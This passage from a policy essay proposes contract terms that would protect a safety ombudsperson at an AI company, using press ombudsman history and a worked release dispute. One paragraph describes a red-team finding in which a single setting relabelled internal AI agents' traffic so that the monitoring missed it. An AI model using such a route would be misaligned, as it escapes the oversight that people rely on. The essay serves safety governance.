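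The evidence on removal is more direct, though it comes from one extreme case. Jacqueline Smith had a fixed term at *Stars and Stripes*, but the Pentagon dismissed her without giving a reason. Schuett and colleagues recommend that removing a board member require both a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct. They would never allow removal over a member's substantive decisions.

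A body outside management, such as an independent trust or an arbitrator, should also decide whether the stated reason for dismissing an ombudsperson is true. At an AI company, the most likely accusation is mishandling confidential information. OpenAI alleged this when it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. A safety ombudsperson would handle such information every day, so a company could probably find a pretext for dismissal if it wanted one.

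The ombudsperson should stay in office, with the same access and right to publish, until the outside body rules. Judges refused to reinstate Smith and the eight inspectors general who sued. Those were government posts, but a critic outside government also should not count on a court to restore the job in time to be useful. A company that suspects a leak could ask the outside body for an urgent order restricting access to the relevant material.

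The post itself also needs protection. There is strong evidence that employers abolish such posts when they stop wanting them, as the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and the sports network ESPN all did. Elliott quotes ESPN as saying in 2018 that the internet had created "a horde of watchdogs". The evidence on how to prevent abolition is much weaker. Estonia's legal protection may never have been seriously tested, and the mandate from Congress apparently did not keep the *Stars and Stripes* post filled.

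A company should therefore have to give a year's notice before it abolishes the post, and publish the ombudsperson's response. If the post stays vacant for more than 90 days, the outside body should fill it. These promises would be stronger in an agreement that the company cannot change alone, like the ones OpenAI made with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

### The reporting line and a second route

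The ombudsperson should answer to a committee of directors who have no part in running the company or its models. All members should receive each report at the same time. Saunders calls a whistleblower phone line to a single director a bad design, because that director could identify the employee and keep an embarrassing concern quiet.

The press record is fairly strong evidence against having an ombudsperson report only to managers, since Byron Calame and the CBS News ombudsman both had superiors whose own conduct was in dispute. The evidence for reporting to a board is weaker, because there is no public record of the *Guardian*'s trust having to choose between the paper's editor and its ombudsman.

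The second route should lead to someone outside the company, such as a regulator or an attorney general. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board, and in exceptional cases to a government body. Saunders proposes sending an employee's concern to all the directors and to outside bodies at the same time. Going step by step lets the company fix a problem quietly, but also gives it time to release the model.

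A reasonable compromise would let the ombudsperson take a concern outside the company after ten days without an adequate answer from the directors, or immediately if the danger is too urgent to wait. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) recommends that the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act similarly protect public disclosures when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious.

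The contract has to permit this second route. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A model can be very dangerous even when the company has broken no law. California's SB 53 now protects some reports about such dangers, but only if the danger is catastrophic. For reports the law doesn't protect, the company should promise in writing not to sue or dismiss an ombudsperson who reports to the named authority.

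The contract should also stop managers from editing these reports or rerouting them, as the Pentagon did with Smith's in March 2026.

If the ombudsperson formally advises against releasing a model and the chief executive disagrees, the company should not release it until the directors have recorded a decision, which they would have five days to make. The ombudsperson could delay a release but not veto it. This clause has no precedent in newspapers, because ombudsmen nearly always investigate after publication. The case for it is inferred entirely from how hard it is to undo a release.

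### Publication and redaction

The right to publish is among the terms best supported by the press record. It let Calame tell readers about his editors' silence, while the CBS News ombudsman had no public outlet. The two posts also differed in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive but not conclusive.

A safety ombudsperson should publish at least quarterly, on a website that the company does not control. An employer that controls the outlet can block criticism without interfering with the critic directly, as the *Washington Post* did when it refused to print some of Ben Bagdikian's columns.

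Unlike newspapers, AI companies need to review an ombudsperson's reports for security risks before publication. This review should have a deadline, because a company could otherwise suppress a report by never finishing the review. Three days should be enough for a one-page notice about a disagreement, and 30 days for a full report. If the company misses the deadline, the ombudsperson should be free to publish a version without technical details.

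The contract should list the only grounds for redaction. According to Charnock and colleagues, Amodei proposed four kinds of information that a company could remove:

- security-sensitive information
- legally privileged information
- commercially sensitive information
- confidential information belonging to third parties

The company could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. The list of grounds for removal is good, but "commercially sensitive" is too broad for an ombudsperson's contract, since almost any serious criticism could reduce sales. A narrower ground would cover only technical or business secrets that a competitor could use. Someone independent who is cleared to see the material should settle disputes.

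The ombudsperson should always be able to say that the company has withheld something and whether the omission affects the conclusion. METR had a similar right in its November 2026 report on Anthropic. Earlier arrangements were less strict. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information from the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. They also note that METR's report on four companies left out some context without marking each omission.

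Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let a company block all the findings as long as the public was told an assessment had taken place. They acknowledge that this could persuade more companies to host evaluators. The clause might be worth accepting for a first trial, but it would make a permanent ombudsperson almost useless when the findings mattered most.

### Access, staff and budget

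*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that without guaranteed access to models, an independent body can evaluate "only what it is allowed to see". Charnock and colleagues would give evaluators the same access as the company's own senior risk staff. They would also require the company to grant further requests unless it gives the evaluator a specific reason for refusing. An ombudsperson should have the same terms, plus the right to report publicly when the company refuses a request.

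Recent work at AI companies supports this clause better than any evidence from newspapers. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues describe a flaw METR found, in which changing a single setting relabelled the agents' traffic so that the monitoring missed it. METR said some of the weaknesses would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Anthropic fixed another flaw less than 24 hours after METR identified it.

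METR and Redwood Research got less access at OpenAI. Their visit after the Hugging Face break-in lasted six days instead of the planned two, but they could not query the model involved.

The press evidence on staff cooperation is mixed, since staff cooperated far more with Okrent than with Calame under the same executive editor. A company should write the duty to cooperate into employment contracts instead of relying on its culture, as the *Guardian* did, because a new chief executive can change the culture. A hostile manager might still say little, but refusing to cooperate would be a breach of contract.

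Newspapers' experience is fairly strong evidence that one person cannot do this job alone. The *Guardian*'s office of four answered fewer than half of the emails it received each day. A safety ombudsperson might receive far fewer complaints, but each could take much longer to investigate. A sensible minimum staff would be an investigator, a lawyer and at least one researcher able to rerun a safety test.

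Funding for the ombudsperson or board should not depend on the chief executive's goodwill. Schuett and colleagues point to Meta, which funded its Oversight Board's trust several years in advance. Caputo proposed setting aside money for OpenAI's safety groups in an amount that would not depend on the company's growth. This term is a precaution, since no case from the press clearly shows an editor cutting an ombudsman's budget to punish criticism.

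### How the terms change for a part-time advisory board

Members of a part-time advisory board cannot investigate much themselves. Axon's ethics board officially met twice a year, with informal contact in between, and Google planned four meetings a year for its council. Such a board needs a small permanent staff with the access described above, or it will see only what the company puts in its meeting papers.

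The board should be able to call its own meetings. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board could not respond properly to an emergency if it could meet urgently only at the company's request. They also point out that rules which sound like formalities can push a board towards inaction. On a board of ten, for example, a motion needs six votes if the rules require a majority of all members, but only four if they require a majority of those present and seven people attend. The lower threshold is probably better for urgent warnings.

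The company should also have to consult the board before certain decisions, such as releasing a model that has crossed a danger threshold. Axon did not consult its board before announcing Taser-carrying drones for schools. Members should be able to publish a dissent and stay on the board, instead of resigning as most of Axon's board members did.

A board is harder to silence than one person because the company would have to remove several people. But the company could get the same result by changing who is eligible to serve, as the Pentagon did at *Stars and Stripes*. The rules on membership therefore need the same protection as the members, and the terms should be staggered so that no chief executive can replace everyone at once.

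Some clauses, such as those on pay during a dispute, matter less for a part-time board, because members with other careers depend less on the job. Their conflicts of interest are a greater concern, because a member may hope for research funding, a contract or a full-time job from the company. Each member should publish these interests every year.

### One disagreement under three sets of terms

A hypothetical company plans to release a model on day 15. On day 1, an engineer tells the safety ombudsperson that the company tested an earlier version for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The company's safety framework requires it to test the final version. The ombudsperson obtains the records, confirms the engineer's account and advises a three-week delay to repeat the test. The chief executive replies that the two versions are nearly identical and that waiting would waste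 time.

The table shows what could happen next. It assumes she gets the records under all three sets of terms, so that access doesn't explain the differences. The *Stars and Stripes* column uses the terms that applied before March 2026.

| Time | CBS-type terms | *Stars and Stripes*-type terms | Proposed terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 5 | She reports to the chief executive | She reports to the chief executive and a committee of legislators | She reports to the chief executive and every member of the directors' safety committee |
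| Day 6 | The chief executive disagrees, and the matter can end there | The chief executive disagrees; the legislators can ask questions but cannot stop the release | The chief executive disagrees; the company must wait for the directors, who have five days |
| Days 7 to 14 | She has no public outlet | She publishes a column on day 8, and the company dismisses her on day 9 without giving a reason | The directors side with the chief executive on day 11, and her one-page notice appears by day 14 |
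| Day 15 | The release goes ahead, and outsiders don't know about the disagreement | The release probably goes ahead, unless the column causes enough trouble | The release goes ahead, and outsiders know who approved it and against what advice |
| Afterwards | She keeps her job, and the company can still advertise that it has an ombudsperson | She writes a last column, and the post may stay empty | She keeps her job and publishes a full report after a review of up to 30 days |

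In all three columns, the company releases the model on time or probably does. Under the proposed terms, the directors know about the missing test when they decide, and they know the public will learn how they decided. That should make them more careful, and it might persuade the chief executive to repeat the test before the dispute reaches them. Both effects are plausible guesses, because the press record includes no comparable decision before publication.

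The notice would not need to contain dangerous information. It could say that the company had not tested the final version for one type of severe harm, that the ombudsperson had advised a three-week delay, and that the directors had disagreed. It should also include the chief executive's reasons, so that experts outside the company could point out any mistake about the need for another test.

The proposed terms would help much less if the directors were close to the chief executive, because they could approve the release in an hour without reading the records. The ombudsperson could then use the second route to report the missing test to the attorney general, who might be able to act if the company had broken its published framework. Under the CBS-type terms, her contract would give her no such route, though any legal protections for employees would still apply.

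Under the *Stars and Stripes*-type terms, the contract would allow the chief executive to dismiss the ombudsperson, and she would know that when she decided whether to publish. The chief executive might still leave her alone, because dismissing her would attract even more attention to the column.

### Leaks and delay

A company could reasonably worry that an ombudsperson with broad access might leak its secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest precautions for embedded evaluators that would also suit an ombudsperson, including company-managed devices, records of what the person opens, and limits on taking copies away. The extra risk should be smaller than with outside evaluators because the ombudsperson would be an employee under the company's usual security rules.

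LawAI raises a related danger. If the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring one of its employees, and a public disclosure about a dangerous capability could help others copy it. These risks are a good reason to limit what an ombudsperson may publish, but a weak objection to the terms proposed here, which protect reports to named bodies and publication after a security review.

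The objection about delay has some force, since Caputo admits that independent safety groups would add friction and use resources. But the delay from the five-day hold is fairly easy to limit. Gomez and colleagues cite a pace of one release every 110 days. If the ombudsperson objected to every release at that pace, and the directors used all five days each time, the holds would take up less than 5% of the calendar. The total delay would be longer at a company that releases models more often, but asking the ombudsperson to start early would shorten it.

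An ombudsperson who objected to every release would also lose credibility with the directors. A bigger danger may be that the directors take the five days and then approve the release automatically. The company should publish how often the directors overrule the ombudsperson, so that outsiders can notice such a pattern.

### Candour and false comfort

Staff may speak less freely if they think a conversation will end up in a public report. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees might censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators cannot see. The evidence from the press is mixed. Some ombudsmen got useful tips from reporters, but Calame expected mostly anonymous comments.

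The ombudsperson can reduce the problem by publishing job titles instead of names and by criticising decisions more than individuals. They should also start each conversation by explaining what can stay private. These steps would not fully solve the problem, because nobody can both promise full confidentiality and report what they learn. A separate organisational ombuds would suit employees who want to talk through a suspicion first.

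The most serious objection is that the post could make people feel safer without making the models safer. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams might assess risks less thoroughly if they expect an ethics board to catch their mistakes. Charnock and colleagues similarly warn that the public might take the mere announcement of a review as evidence that a company's practices were adequate. The Federal Communications Commission, for example, welcomed the CBS News post before anyone held it.

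Each quarter, the ombudsperson could publish how many concerns they received, how many recommendations the company rejected, and how many requests for information it refused. The ombudsperson should also be free to correct the company publicly if it exaggerates what the post has achieved.

A company might accept only some of these terms. It could easily agree to a generous salary, a large staff and a fixed term but refuse the limits on dismissal and the right to publish. Such a post might still improve decisions inside the company, but outsiders would have no good way to know, and the company could cite the post whenever someone proposed a regulator. A company that wants only private advice should call the person a safety adviser, not an ombudsperson.
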